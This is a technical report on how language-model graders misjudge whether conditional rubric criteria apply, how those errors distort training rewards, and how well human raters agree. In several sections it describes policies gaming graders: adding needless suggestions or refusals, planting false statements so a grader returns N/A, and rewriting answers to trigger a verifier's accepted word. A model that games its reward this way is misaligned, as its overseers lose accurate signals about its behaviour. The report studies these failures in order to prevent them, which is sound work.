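# Applicability Errors and Fulfillment Errors When Language Models Grade Criteria

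## Two questions inside one verdict

A language model that grades another model's answer against a written requirement can make two kinds of mistake. An applicability error is a mistake about whether the requirement applies to the case, and a fulfillment error is a mistake about whether the answer did what the requirement demanded. The distinction matters for requirements that apply only under a condition, such as "if the user says they are under 18, the reply must suggest involving a parent".

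Grading of this kind starts from a rubric, which *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) defines as a set of criteria for a given prompt, each covering something to evaluate, such as correctness or safety. The grader, a language model that many papers call a judge, reads the conversation, the response and one or more criteria, and returns a verdict on each criterion. The model that wrote the response is the policy, a term from reinforcement learning. Developers use the verdicts both to score benchmarks and to reward models in training, as Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, point out. The arithmetic can be very simple. In *RubricArmor* (2026), the grader returns v = 1 for a pass and v = 0 for a fail on each of m criteria, and the reward is the share of criteria passed:

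s = (v₁ + v₂ + … + vₘ) / m

The formula has no place for a criterion that does not apply.

A conditional criterion has two parts, a trigger and a required action. *CompliBench* (Yang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) divides the rules for contact-center agents in the same way. In one of its examples, when the user requests a human agent, the assistant must transfer the call immediately. *AGENTIF* (Qi, Peng and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark built from the instructions of 50 working AI agents, puts condition-based constraints at about 42.6% of real-world applications. To grade a conditional criterion, a model must decide whether the trigger holds and, if it does, whether the response performed the action.

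### The nine outcomes

Suppose a user asks a chatbot how to open a savings account, and the grader applies the criterion about parents. If the user wrote "I'm 15" and the reply suggests bringing a parent to the bank, the true verdict is "met". If the reply to the same user only lists documents to bring, the true verdict is "violated". If the user wrote "I'm 34", the true verdict is "not applicable" (N/A), whatever the reply contains. The grader can return any of these three verdicts in each case, which makes nine combinations of true and returned verdicts.

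| True verdict | Graded "met" | Graded "violated" | Graded "N/A" |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Met** | Correct | Fulfillment error: false fail | Applicability error: under-application |
| **Violated** | Fulfillment error: false pass | Correct | Applicability error: under-application |
| **N/A** | Applicability error: over-application | Applicability error: over-application | Correct |

In both fulfillment errors, the grader judges the trigger correctly. In a false fail, the reply to the 15-year-old advises going "with your mum or dad", but the grader marks a violation because it is looking for the word "parent". In a false pass, the reply mentions that parents often open accounts for their children but never suggests that this user involve a parent, and the grader accepts the remark as meeting the criterion.

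Under-application happens when the grader overlooks "I'm 15" because it appeared several messages earlier. The grader then marks the criterion N/A whether or not the reply mentioned a parent. If the reply didn't mention one, a real violation goes unrecorded.

Over-application can occur when the 34-year-old asks on behalf of a 15-year-old daughter. A grader that mistakes the daughter's age for the user's will treat the criterion as binding. It will return "violated" if the reply lists only documents, and perhaps "met" if the reply tells the user to accompany the daughter. Both verdicts are wrong, although the second looks harmless. The criterion did not apply, so there was no fulfillment for the grader to judge correctly or incorrectly. If a grader instead returns N/A on a binding criterion, we cannot tell from the verdict how it would have judged the reply.

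### What a two-way verdict conceals

Many graders cannot return N/A. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026), for example, has its grader write a short critique and then answer true or false on whether the response meets the rubric item. If the criterion about parents comes up with a 34-year-old user, such a grader can defensibly answer "true", because the reply did not break the rule, or "false", because the reply did not suggest a parent. Two graders that understood the conversation equally well can therefore disagree, and the reward depends on which reading the grader chooses.

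The larger problem with a single verdict is that it hides why the grader was wrong. Two graders might each wrongly return "not met", one because it mistook the daughter's age for the user's, the other because it missed the words "mum or dad" in a reply to a user who really was 15. The records look identical, but the first grader needs help reading the trigger and the second needs help recognizing a paraphrase.

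In *LLM-Based Policy Compliance Verification of Loan Applications*, Voboril (2026) tested a working loan checker at an Austrian bank, using a language model to check 11 loan applications against 36 lending rules. The verdict "compliant" covered both rules that an application satisfied and rules that did not apply to it. Of the 396 checks, 290 came back compliant, and that total includes an unknown number in which the rule did not apply. The checker also tended to flag too much, and users could not tell from a false "non-compliant" verdict alone whether the rule did not apply or the model had overlooked evidence. The checker did sometimes judge correctly both whether a rule applied and whether it was met. One rule required a full environmental and social questionnaire from companies above a turnover threshold and a shorter form from those below it. The model placed the company below the threshold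 and then correctly reported that the shorter form was missing.

A correct verdict can also hide an error. If a system counts N/A as "met", a grader that mistakes the 34-year-old for a minor and then finds a parent mentioned in the reply will reach the expected verdict by accident. Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, guarded against this when testing whether graders notice that an answer cites a replaced document. They counted a catch only when the grader named the document and objected to it because it had been replaced; a complaint about the document's content did not count. The benchmark by Yang and colleagues is stricter on compliant turns of a dialogue, where the grader must name the governing rule as well as give the right verdict. On violating turns, the grader only has to flag the violation, even if it cites the wrong rule.

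Avoiding the ambiguity requires at least three labels: applies and satisfied, applies but not satisfied, and does not apply. *IFRS Compliance Verification* (Akasukpe, Yang and colleagues, 2026) defines similar labels for accounting rules.

### "Not applicable" and "cannot assess"

A fourth verdict, "cannot assess", is often confused with N/A. It means that the evidence is too thin to decide, whereas N/A means that the criterion doesn't apply to the case, which a grader can conclude with full confidence.

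The wording of the trigger often determines whether the right verdict is "not applicable" or "cannot assess". If the trigger is "if the user says they are under 18" and the user never mentions an age, the criterion is not applicable. If the trigger is "if the user is under 18", the same silence leaves the user's age unknown, and the right verdict is "cannot assess". Limited evidence can also affect the second question, whether the reply meets the criterion. If the log cuts the reply off after one sentence, the grader may know that the user is 15 but be unable to tell whether the reply later mentioned a parent.

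He, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Can JEV Support Clinical Trial Criteria Assessment?*, keep all four verdicts separate when models compare patient records with the entry conditions of clinical trials. Their "insufficient" label means that the record lacks information, not that the model has low confidence. For example, a record may document a symptom but not its duration, which leaves open any condition that depends on duration. In the one dataset that uses all four labels, the 774 test cases include 243 with insufficient information and only 36 where the condition did not apply. If these two labels were merged, 87% of the cases in the merged category would be missing evidence, and a grader could score well on it with almost no ability to judge applicability. Models also fail to use the "insufficient" label when they should. On a second dataset, the general-purpose model Qwen Flash recognized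 9.9% of the cases with insufficient information and gave a definite answer on nearly all the rest, while JEV, a model that only chooses among fixed options, recognized 56.3%.

Grading software makes these distinctions differently. *Autorubric*, an open-source grading framework (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), gives yes-or-no criteria the options "met", "unmet" and "cannot assess", with no N/A. For multiple-choice criteria, its prompt offers "NA", but only for questions that the grader cannot answer, for instance because an attachment is missing. Rao and Callison-Burch's later comparison of graders combines both meanings in a single option, "Cannot assess / not applicable". Voboril's loan checker keeps missing information separate but counts N/A as "compliant".

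These choices affect scoring. Autorubric lets its user skip an unassessable criterion, give it zero, give it partial credit or treat it as failed. Skipping naturally suits a criterion that does not apply, but a cautious designer may prefer to count missing evidence as a failure. If both cases share one label, the designer cannot treat them differently. Such choices can also distort agreement figures. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) had judges answer pass, fail or not applicable for each criterion, then excluded both N/A and missing verdicts when it computed how often pairs of judges differed. Two judges who disagreed about whether a criterion applied therefore added nothing to the measured disagreement.

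### The policy can miss the trigger too

The policy reads the trigger when it writes the response, and the grader reads it when it checks the response. If the policy overlooks "I'm 15" and leaves out the parent, the response is faulty and "violated" is the correct verdict. The policy's oversight is not an applicability error, because this report uses that term only for mistakes in grading.

Qi and colleagues studied the policy's side, which they call "condition check". They took the conditional constraints that four models had failed, deleted the condition from each, and ran the models again. If a model now complied, they concluded that it could perform the action but had failed to notice that the condition was met. Such cases made up more than 30% of the failures. The models, among them GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, date from 2024 and early 2025, so the share may be different today.

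Grader errors can inflate a figure like this one. The benchmark first checks whether each condition holds, using GPT-4o for checks that need a language model, and excludes untriggered constraints from the score. If GPT-4o wrongly treats an untriggered constraint as triggered, the benchmark records a failure even though the policy was right to ignore the constraint. When the researchers then delete the condition, the policy complies, and the experiment counts the case as the policy's failure to check the condition. Qi and colleagues do not report how often this happened, so some of the 30% may be the grader's errors rather than the policy's.

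### Triggers that are hard to settle

The savings-account example has a clear trigger, but many criteria do not, and for some of them it is hard to tell whether a grading mistake is an applicability error or a fulfillment error.

A user may imply the trigger without stating it. Someone who mentions tenth-grade homework is probably under 18 but has not said so, and a grader who reads literally will give a different verdict from one who reads for intent. *Same Rule, Different Verdicts* (Han and Kim, 2026) tests six inexpensive models on 36 short support dialogues in which the client conveys the decisive fact only indirectly. The share of verdicts that followed the literal reading ranged from 43% to 92% across the models. A language model wrote the items and supplied the intended readings, and no person labeled the cases, so the results show how much the models differ in reading such triggers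 but not which of them erred.

Sometimes the wording of the rule is at fault. *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (2026) audits the written rules that AI agents must follow, and it lists "implicit precondition" as one kind of loophole, in which a rule depends on an undefined concept. A criterion that begins "if the user is vulnerable" would be an example. When competent people could defend either answer about whether a criterion applies, the criterion isn't clear enough to call one of those answers an applicability error.

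An exception is the reverse of a trigger, because the criterion doesn't apply when the exception is present. "Suggest involving a parent, unless the user says that a parent already knows" applies only when the user is a minor who hasn't said that a parent knows. A grader that misses the exception over-applies the criterion, and one that finds an exception where there is none under-applies it. Voboril's rules store the condition and the exception in separate fields, and *AgentRx* (2026), a tool for diagnosing failures of AI agents, separates the event that triggers a constraint from the check itself. Phrasing alone can change a verdict. Han and Kim wrote the same requirements once with a condition and once with an exception. Single models gave the two versions different verdicts in 14.9% of cases when the criteria were in Korean and 11.0% when they were in English, so at least one verdict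 in each of those pairs must be wrong.

Other triggers depend on the response. Qi and colleagues give the example "if the output exceeds 100 words, include the keyword paper". The grader has to read the response to decide whether this criterion applies, so misreading it can cause an applicability error. The policy also gains some control over which criteria apply, since this one doesn't apply to a 90-word answer.

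The type of error also doesn't reveal its cause. In one of Han and Kim's cases, the criterion was that a counselor "does not finish the final turn without summarizing". Claude Haiku 4.5 recognized that the counselor had summarized, but returned "violated". This false fail came from reversing the criterion rather than misreading the dialogue.

### Names in the literature

"Applicability error" and "fulfillment error" are descriptive labels, and the field has no settled vocabulary. *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* uses "scope" for whether a clause covers the scenario. *Health-SCORE* (2026) has a model rate each criterion's relevance to a health question on a five-point scale and keeps the criteria with higher ratings. *PReMISE* (2026) uses the word "applicability", but its grader judges whether a response to the prompt could meaningfully succeed or fail on the criterion. Relevance in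 this sense is looser than a trigger. For example, a criterion about parental involvement may seem relevant to any question about children's bank accounts, including one from a 34-year-old. In work on clinical trials, "eligibility" usually means that the patient qualifies for the trial, which depends on many criteria together and doesn't show whether any one of them applies.

### Agreement beyond chance

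Studies of graders and of human raters often report Cohen's kappa in place of the plain percentage of matching verdicts. Kappa corrects for the agreement that two raters would reach by chance, given how often each of them uses each label:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means chance-level agreement, and negative values mean agreement worse than chance.

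Suppose two raters decide whether the criterion about parents applies to each of 100 conversations. They agree that it applies in 5 and that it does not apply in 85. They disagree on the other 10, and each rater answers "applies" in 5 of those. Observed agreement is therefore 0.90. Each rater answers "applies" in 10% of cases, so chance agreement is 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82, and kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44. If each rater had used each label half the time, chance agreement would have been 0.50, and the same 90% observed agreement would have given a kappa of 0.80.

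In practice, raw agreement can be well above kappa on the same data. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review, cites a study with raw agreement of 0.80 and a kappa of 0.59. In Autorubric's test on chemistry exams, the grader matched the human mark on one criterion for 93.1% of 29 answers, but kappa was zero. Nearly all the students had met that criterion, and a grader that always answered "met" would have done as well.

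Rare triggers lower kappa in this way. If few users are minors, raters can agree on applicability as often as on fulfillment and still have a lower kappa for applicability, so comparing the two questions also requires the raw agreement and the frequency of each label. Han and Kim computed a single kappa over all three verdicts, which cannot support this comparison because it does not distinguish disagreement over whether the trigger held from disagreement over what the response did.

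## How each error changes a training reward

Reinforcement learning makes a policy more likely to produce responses that received more reward than others. A grading error therefore matters mainly because of which behavior it makes more rewarding, and much less because of its effect on the average reward. In a small model, over-application differs from the other three errors in this respect.

### The model

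Take one conditional criterion that requires a behavior, such as suggesting that a parent come along, and suppose that a grader checks it on many prompts. Five rates describe the grading:

- p, the applicability rate, is the share of prompts on which the criterion truly applies.
- o, the over-application rate, is the share of inapplicable cases that the grader treats as binding.
- u, the under-application rate, is the share of applicable cases that the grader marks N/A.
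- f₁, the false-pass rate, is the share of violations that the grader passes.
- f₂, the false-fail rate, is the share of compliant responses that the grader fails.

The policy performs the behavior in a fraction a of the cases where the criterion applies and a fraction b of the cases where it does not.

Once the grader treats the criterion as binding, it looks for the behavior. If the policy performs the behavior with probability x, the grader passes the response with probability

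m(x) = (1 − f₂)x + f₁(1 − x) = f₁ + (1 − f₁ − f₂)x

The model assumes that the errors are independent and that the grader spots the behavior equally well whether or not it was right to apply the criterion.

If N/A earns full credit, the expected reward is

R(full) = p[u + (1 − u)m(a)] + (1 − p)[(1 − o) + o·m(b)]

The first half covers prompts where the criterion applies. The grader either misses the trigger and awards 1, or grades the behavior. On the remaining prompts, the grader either returns N/A and awards 1, or wrongly grades the behavior. If N/A earns zero, only the graded cases contribute:

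R(zero) = p(1 − u)m(a) + (1 − p)o·m(b)

A scorer can also drop the criterion whenever the grader returns N/A, which is what the skip option in Rao and Callison-Burch's framework does. The average then runs only over cases that the grader considered applicable:

R(drop) = R(zero) / [p(1 − u) + (1 − p)o]

This formula gives the average for one criterion over many prompts. Within the rubric for a single response, dropping a criterion has the same effect as giving it the average score of the other criteria. If the others average 0.7, the response scores 0.7, as it would if the dropped criterion had also scored 0.7.

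Multiplying out the full-credit and zero-credit formulas gives the same expression for both:

R = K + (1 − f₁ − f₂)[p(1 − u)a + (1 − p)o·b]

The policy can change a and b but not K, which depends on the grader and the credit rule. The term with a is the genuine incentive to perform the behavior where the criterion applies. The term with b is a false incentive to perform it elsewhere, and it is zero when o is zero. Under-application and both fulfillment errors weaken existing incentives, while over-application creates a new one.

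### Three policies

Let p = 0.2 and let N/A earn full credit. One policy suggests a parent only to minors, a second suggests a parent to everyone, and a third never does.

| Policy | True reward | With o = u = 0.15 | With f₁ = f₂ = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only when it applies | 1 | 0.88 | 0.97 |
| Always | 1 | 1 | 0.97 |
| Never | 0.8 | 0.71 | 0.83 |

With applicability errors, the policy that behaves correctly loses 0.12. Adults write 80% of the prompts, and in 15% of those the grader mistakes the adult for a minor and fails the reply for not mentioning a parent (0.8 × 0.15 = 0.12). The "always" policy loses nothing, because its replies pass whether or not the grader thinks the trigger is met. Training on this reward would teach the policy to tell adults to bring a parent to the bank.

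Symmetric fulfillment errors do not change the order of the policies. "Always" and "only when it applies" still tie, but the gap between complying and never complying shrinks from 0.20 to 0.14, because the errors multiply it by 1 − f₁ − f₂, which is 0.7 here. The same factor shrinks the false incentive to always comply. If all four error rates were 0.15, "always" would lead "only when it applies" by 0.084 instead of 0.12.

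Giving N/A verdicts zero credit instead of full credit does not remove the false incentive. The true rewards for the three policies are then 0.2, 0.2 and 0, and applicability errors change them to 0.17, 0.29 and 0. "Always" still leads "only when it applies" by 0.12, because the lead is (1 − p)o under either rule. However, the errors lower the average reward over the three policies from 0.93 to 0.86 under full credit and raise it from 0.13 to 0.15 under zero credit. A developer who watched only the average would find the grading too strict under full credit and too lenient under zero credit, although the false incentive is the same in both. If the scorer drops N/A verdicts, the three policies earn 0.59, 1 and 0, and the lead grows to 0.41.

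### What could offset the false incentive

The true reward is the same for "always" and "only when it applies", because the criterion does not cover adults. Any penalty for a needless suggestion has to come from other criteria in the rubric. Suppose this penalty is k, measured on the same scale. On a prompt without the trigger, the suggestion then gains o on average and loses k, so leaving it out earns a higher reward only if k is larger than o.

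In some rubrics, k is close to zero. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tested this by editing an untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and recording how a standard rubric reward changed. Adding a needless high-risk test raised the reward by 0.3 points, while a harmless paraphrase changed it by about one point. Naming a relevant item without analyzing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. After training on such rewards, a 4-billion-parameter model wrote answers four times as long. Its rubric score rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on held-out criteria written by physicians fell from 54.1 to 26.0.

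According to that study, the loss came from adding up scores for separate criteria, and regrouping the same criteria so that they had to be met together recovered a third of it. The results are therefore not evidence of applicability errors, but they do show that a policy will add unrequested material when doing so raises the reward and no criterion forbids it. Over-application creates that kind of reward.

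One remedy that follows from the model is to grade the opposite case too. If the rubric also contains "if the user is an adult, do not tell them to bring a parent", a grader with o = 0.15 will reward the needless suggestion in 15% of adult cases and penalize it in 85%. The error then resembles symmetric noise, which weakens the right incentive without creating a wrong one. Instructions with an "else" branch already cover both cases. *LsrIF* (2026) trains models on such instructions, using GPT-4.1 to decide from the input whether the condition holds, so that the inactive branch does not affect the reward. If GPT-4.1 chose the wrong branch at a rate e, and no response could satisfy both branches, following the correct branch would still earn 1 − 2e more on average than following the other, which is positive when e is below one half. Most conditional criteria have no else branch, and adding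 an opposite criterion makes sense only if the behavior is unwanted when the condition is false.

### Prohibitions

The same arithmetic holds for prohibitions, with doing and refraining swapped. Under the criterion "if the user is under 18, do not recommend a credit card", a policy that withholds the recommendation only from minors earns 0.88, one that withholds it from everyone earns 1, and one that never withholds it earns 0.71. Over-applying a prohibition produces needless refusals rather than the needless additions that result from over-applying a requirement.

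Which effect dominates depends on the rubric. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, separated criteria that reward the presence of content from criteria that penalize errors or unwanted content. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* reports that the first kind carried 90.2% of the weight in their rubrics, so over-application there would mostly encourage additions. The survey also describes how easily a policy can make some of these additions. It can satisfy a criterion about advising the user to consult a healthcare provider by appending a standard disclaimer to every answer, as the "always" policy would.

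### Rare triggers

Over-application can happen only on prompts without the trigger, and when triggers are rare, nearly all prompts are of this kind. The share of "applies" verdicts that are correct is

p(1 − u) / [p(1 − u) + (1 − p)o]

With the numbers above, this is 0.17 / 0.29, or about 59%, even though the grader judges applicability correctly on 85% of prompts. The table keeps o = u = 0.15 and varies only how often the trigger occurs.

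| Applicability rate p | Genuine incentive p(1 − u) | False incentive (1 − p)o | Correct "applies" verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.425 | 0.075 | 85% |
| 0.20 | 0.170 | 0.120 | 59% |
| 0.15 | 0.128 | 0.128 | 50% |
| 0.05 | 0.043 | 0.143 | 23% |

When the applicability rate p is below 15%, this grader gives more total reward for the behavior on prompts that don't call for it than on prompts where the criterion requires it. At p = 0.05, the over-application rate would have to fall from 15% to about 0.5% for 90% of the grader's "applies" verdicts to be correct. Fulfillment errors matter less as applicable prompts become rarer, because these errors can affect the reward only on those prompts. At p = 0.05, a false-fail rate of 15% lowers a fully compliant policy's average reward by less than 0.01.

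### Comparing several responses to one prompt

The averages above leave out how current training methods use rewards. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the policy writes several responses to the same prompt, and the algorithm scores each one against the others:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely. If a criterion's trigger is in the prompt, such as the user's age, the criterion truly applies either to every response in the group or to none.

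If the grader under-applies a criterion to every response in a group, they all receive the same credit for it, and subtracting the group mean removes that credit. The policy then learns nothing from the criterion on that prompt. This holds whether an inapplicable criterion is given full credit, given zero credit or dropped, because the three rules only shift or rescale all the rewards in the group alike. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025) show in *Noise-corrected GRPO* that standardization cancels such changes.

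If the grader over-applies the criterion to the whole group, the responses that mention a parent pass and the others fail. The responses should tie on this criterion, but the grader produces a clear preference that looks the same as the one it would produce for a real minor. Prompts marked N/A contribute no comparison, so everything the policy learns from this criterion comes from the "applies" verdicts, 41% of which are wrong in the running example.

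Dividing by the standard deviation can amplify the effect of an error. In Rao and Callison-Burch's training run, each prompt had 7.44 criteria on average, so one criterion moved the raw reward by only about 0.13. But if four of eight responses mention a parent and all eight tie on everything else, GRPO turns that small difference into advantages of about +1 and −1. The spurious criterion then determines the whole update for that prompt. Gupta and Joshi (2026) explain in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of verifier error, that a variant called Dr. GRPO omits the division. Without it, the false preference stays in proportion to the criterion's weight.

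*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, 2026) compares shared errors with separate ones on programming problems, each with three unit tests that serve as the criteria. The researchers reversed 10% of test results, either for all responses to a prompt at once or separately for each response. Qwen3 8B reached a best score of 0.900 on held-out problems when trained on clean results, 0.893 with shared errors, and 0.854 with separate errors. Each noisy setting had only two runs, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

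The result suggests that errors shared by a group do less damage when they are random and symmetric. When reversals occur independently, they occasionally push the policy the wrong way, but correct verdicts push it the right way more often. The wrong pushes from over-application accumulate because, on prompts without the trigger, a correct verdict gives no push to offset them.

Real graders may also make the same mistake every time on the same kind of prompt, a case that Plesner and colleagues explicitly leave out. A grader that never recognizes "tenth-grade homework" as a sign of youth gives the policy no direct incentive to suggest a parent to such users. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) make the corresponding point in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* about verifiers that reject every answer from one domain, where training can at best plateau. A grader can also consistently over-apply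 a criterion, for example by always mistaking a daughter's age for the user's. An over-application rate of 15% may mean a 15% chance of error on every prompt, or certain error on 15% of prompts. In the second case, the policy can learn to recognize those prompts, and a cost k that would deter the behavior elsewhere will not deter it there.

### Errors that vary with the response

The grader can also make an applicability error on some responses to a prompt but not others. If these errors are random, the average incentives still match the model, but the credit rule matters again. On a prompt from a minor, a response that fails the criterion but is wrongly marked N/A goes unpenalized under full credit, while one that meets it loses a deserved reward under zero credit. Either way, the comparison within the group becomes noisier.

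An error is more serious when it depends on what the response contains, because the policy can then learn to cause it. Suppose a reply to a 15-year-old begins "As an adult, you can open the account online", and the grader takes the user's age from the reply instead of from the user's message. If N/A verdicts earn full credit, this false statement earns the credit without the required suggestion. If they earn zero credit, the policy instead gains by making the criterion look applicable, for instance by adding "if you are under 18, bring a parent" to every reply. If the scorer drops N/A verdicts, the policy gains by making criteria the response would fail look inapplicable and those it would pass look applicable.

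Egashira and colleagues studied errors of this type with arithmetic problems, where they could compute the correct reward exactly. In some runs, their verifier accepted any answer containing a chosen word. Gupta and Joshi report that policies solved 85.6% of problems on the first attempt with a correct verifier, 64.3% when the word was "Certainly", and 0.6% when it was "python". The policy that learned to write "Certainly" still did the arithmetic, but the one rewarded for "python" wrote code it could not run and then stated an arbitrary number.

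Egashira and colleagues attribute the difference to how common the rewarded pattern is before training and whether it tends to accompany correct answers. If they are right, a false N/A would probably do the most harm when the policy already produces the misleading phrase fairly often and responses with that phrase tend to omit the required action.

### Whether the two errors bias rewards in opposite directions

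It is tempting to say that applicability errors push rewards one way and fulfillment errors the other. The model does not support this as a general rule. Let c be the credit for N/A. Each error, taken alone, changes the expected reward as follows:

| Error | Change in expected reward | If N/A earns 1 | If N/A earns 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over-application | (1 − p)o(b − c) | Lowers it | Raises it |
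| Under-application | p·u(c − a) | Raises it | Lowers it |
| False pass | p·f₁(1 − a) | Raises it | Raises it |
| False fail | −p·f₂·a | Lowers it | Lowers it |

At the extremes of a and b, some of these changes are zero. Each category contains one error that raises the reward and one that lowers it, so whether a category raises or lowers the average reward depends on the rates of its two errors and on the policy. In the three-policy example under full credit, applicability errors lower the correct policy's average reward by 0.12, and fulfillment errors lower it by 0.03. For the "never" policy, applicability errors lower the average by 0.09, and fulfillment errors raise it by 0.03. With these error rates, the two categories move the average in opposite directions only for a policy that complies less than half the time, as a policy might early in training.

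The narrower claim that over-application and under-application have opposite effects on the average holds more often. It is true when N/A earns either full or zero credit, although which error raises the average depends on the credit rule. It fails when the credit lies between b and a, which can easily happen when the scorer drops N/A verdicts. For example, if a response earns 0.7 on its other criteria, wrongly dropping a criterion it met and wrongly adding one it did not meet both lower its score.

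Two graders can produce the same average reward even if only one of them rewards needless behavior, so comparing average rewards cannot show which error a grader makes.

### Training studies with noisy verifiers

Most experiments on faulty rewards use mathematics or programming, where a verifier marks a whole answer right or wrong. They compare false positives (wrong answers marked right) with false negatives (right answers marked wrong). For a criterion that always applies, these are the false passes and false fails in the model above.

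Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) derived in *Rate or Fate?* how random errors of this kind affect learning under GRPO. The direction of learning depends on J = 1 − false-positive rate − false-negative rate, the same factor that shrank the gap between the policies. The policy improves if J is positive, drifts if J is zero, and gets worse if J is negative.

Their experiments with a 3-billion-parameter model on Python problems fit this pattern. The model initially solved about 12.8% of problems. After training, it solved 20.8% with correct rewards, 18.6% at J = 0.7, 13.4% at J = 0 and 0.16% at J = −0.1. El Mansouri and colleagues prove that the factor scales the learning signal exactly in Dr. GRPO, while GRPO's division by the standard deviation adds a further factor. Whether noise also lowers the final accuracy depends on the training setup. Rad and colleagues predict that noise slows learning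 without lowering final accuracy if training has no penalty for departing from the original model. With such a penalty, they predict that accuracy settles at a level that depends on J, and El Mansouri and colleagues prove that noise lowers this level.

Rad and colleagues compared the two errors directly by holding J at 0.3 and producing the noise in two ways. The model reached 16.0% with 70% false negatives and no false positives, and 14.6% with 70% false positives and no false negatives. Gupta and Joshi cite this experiment for their conclusion that false positives do more harm at equal J. However, the difference is 1.4 points on one task with one small model. Rad and colleagues' theory also predicts the opposite late in training, when the remaining errors should disappear faster if there are no false negatives. The runs may have been too short to reach that stage.

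El Mansouri and colleagues' results with real reward models also complicate the ranking, because a low false-positive rate did not guarantee good training. They estimated that one reward model accepted 2.0% of wrong answers and rejected 39.2% of right ones, while another accepted 21.6% and rejected 32.4%. The first has the higher J, yet it trained worse policies. On a set of school mathematics problems, a 1-billion-parameter Llama model reached 52.5% with the first and 64.0% with the second. The two reward models differ in other ways, however, and the researchers estimated the false-positive rates on wrong answers they had made by changing numbers, which may be easier to catch than a policy's own mistakes.

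Other studies show that neither error is always harmless or always destructive. Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *TinyV*, added a small model to recover correct answers that a rule-based checker had rejected, and pass rates on one set of hard problems rose by up to 10%. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained models with programming tests that let some wrong programs through. The share of reward going to wrong programs stayed flat in two model families and fell in a third, although close to half of the undeserved reward went to programs with real bugs. Plesner and colleagues warn that an experiment cannot rank the two errors if each error affects a whole group of responses at once. Accepting every response and rejecting every response both remove the comparison within the group, so swapping the false-positive and false-negative rates changes nothing.

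These findings do not transfer directly to applicability errors, because the credit rule determines whether over-application is a false negative or a false positive. Under full credit, a reply that rightly leaves out the parent should receive 1 but receives 0, a false negative. Under zero credit, a needless suggestion should receive 0 but receives 1, a false positive. The incentive is the same in both cases, so a developer who concluded from Rad and colleagues that false negatives are safer, and gave N/A full credit for that reason, would relabel the problem without reducing it.

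In these experiments, the closest parallel to over-application under full credit is a false negative. Egashira and colleagues built a verifier that rejected every answer written in English. The Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese, its arithmetic then improved, and the researchers classified the outcome as a delay, the mildest of their three categories. The model lost little arithmetic accuracy, but an English-speaking user would have noticed a large change. With over-application, the policy likewise avoids wrong rejections by adopting a behavior that nobody wanted, while the criterion's true reward stays at 1 throughout.

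None of these experiments varied applicability errors alone. Gupta and Joshi sort the errors in their 58 studies by whether they accept or reject and whether they are random or systematic, but have no category for a criterion that did not apply. *LsrIF* comes closest because its reward depends on a separate verdict about the condition, but a test would have to corrupt that verdict at known rates without changing how the response is graded. The claim that over-application teaches a policy to perform a behavior everywhere therefore rests on the derivation and indirect evidence from training.

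## How well people agree on each question

Estimating any of the error rates in the model above requires reference labels, which usually come from people. If two people often disagree about whether a criterion applies, a grader's measured over-application rate depends partly on whose label the researcher kept. Among the studies that measured agreement on both questions, agreement on applicability is lower than on fulfillment in some and higher in others, and several of the gaps are small. These results do not support the common assumption that people generally agree less on applicability.

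### Studies that measured both questions

Most of these studies come from medicine, where researchers have long checked patient records against conditional criteria such as "people aged 65 or over should receive an influenza vaccine". A reviewer decides whether the patient is eligible, which is the applicability question, and then whether the record shows that the patient received the care.

McGlynn, Asch and colleagues (2003), in *The Quality of Health Care Delivered to Adults in the United States*, applied 439 such indicators to the records of 6,712 adults. Twenty trained nurses read the charts, and the researchers repeated the review for a random 4% of participants. Average kappa was 0.83 for whether the patient had a given condition, 0.76 for whether the patient was eligible for a given indicator, and 0.80 for scoring the indicator. Agreement was lowest on eligibility, but only by 0.04.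 It was highest on whether the patient had the condition, which is also part of what determines whether many indicators apply.

Agreement in an Australian program followed the opposite order overall, with a higher kappa for eligibility (0.76) than for whether the care met the indicator (0.71). Wiles, de Wet and colleagues (2019) report these figures in *The quality of preventive care for pre-school aged children*, based on six nurses' assessments of mock records of children's care. For preventive care alone, kappa was lower for eligibility (0.49) than for whether the care met the indicator (0.69), but each figure is based on 42 comparisons, and the confidence intervals overlap (0.41 to 0.57 for eligibility, 0.51 to 0.86 for the care).

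Scinto (2001), in *The case for comprehensive quality indicator reliability assessment*, had different reviewers independently read the records of 356 pneumonia patients. Kappa, adjusted for how common each answer was, was 0.63 for overall eligibility, 0.65 to 0.85 for whether patients received the care, and 0.68 to 1.0 for the separate facts behind these judgments. Reviewers therefore agreed less on overall eligibility than on any single fact. A trigger with several parts can easily lower agreement in this way. If a trigger has five parts and two raters agree on each part 95% of the time, independently of the other parts, they agree on all five in only 77% of cases, though they may still reach the same overall verdict in some of the rest.

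A simpler trigger gave a very different result in *Using electronic health records to measure physician performance for acute conditions* (2009). Two reviewers examined 688 visits with a billing diagnosis of pneumonia and decided which were primary care visits for acute pneumonia. They agreed that 198 were and differed on 12, for a kappa of 0.96. On the 12 measures of care, kappa ranged from 0.66 to 0.97. The trigger could still be hard to automate. Both reviewers excluded more than two-thirds of the visits, so software that relied on the billing code would have applied the criteria to hundreds of visits they did not cover.

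| Study | Kappa, applicability | Kappa, fulfillment |
|---|---|---|
| McGlynn and colleagues | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| Wiles and colleagues, all conditions | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| Wiles and colleagues, preventive care | 0.49 | 0.69 |
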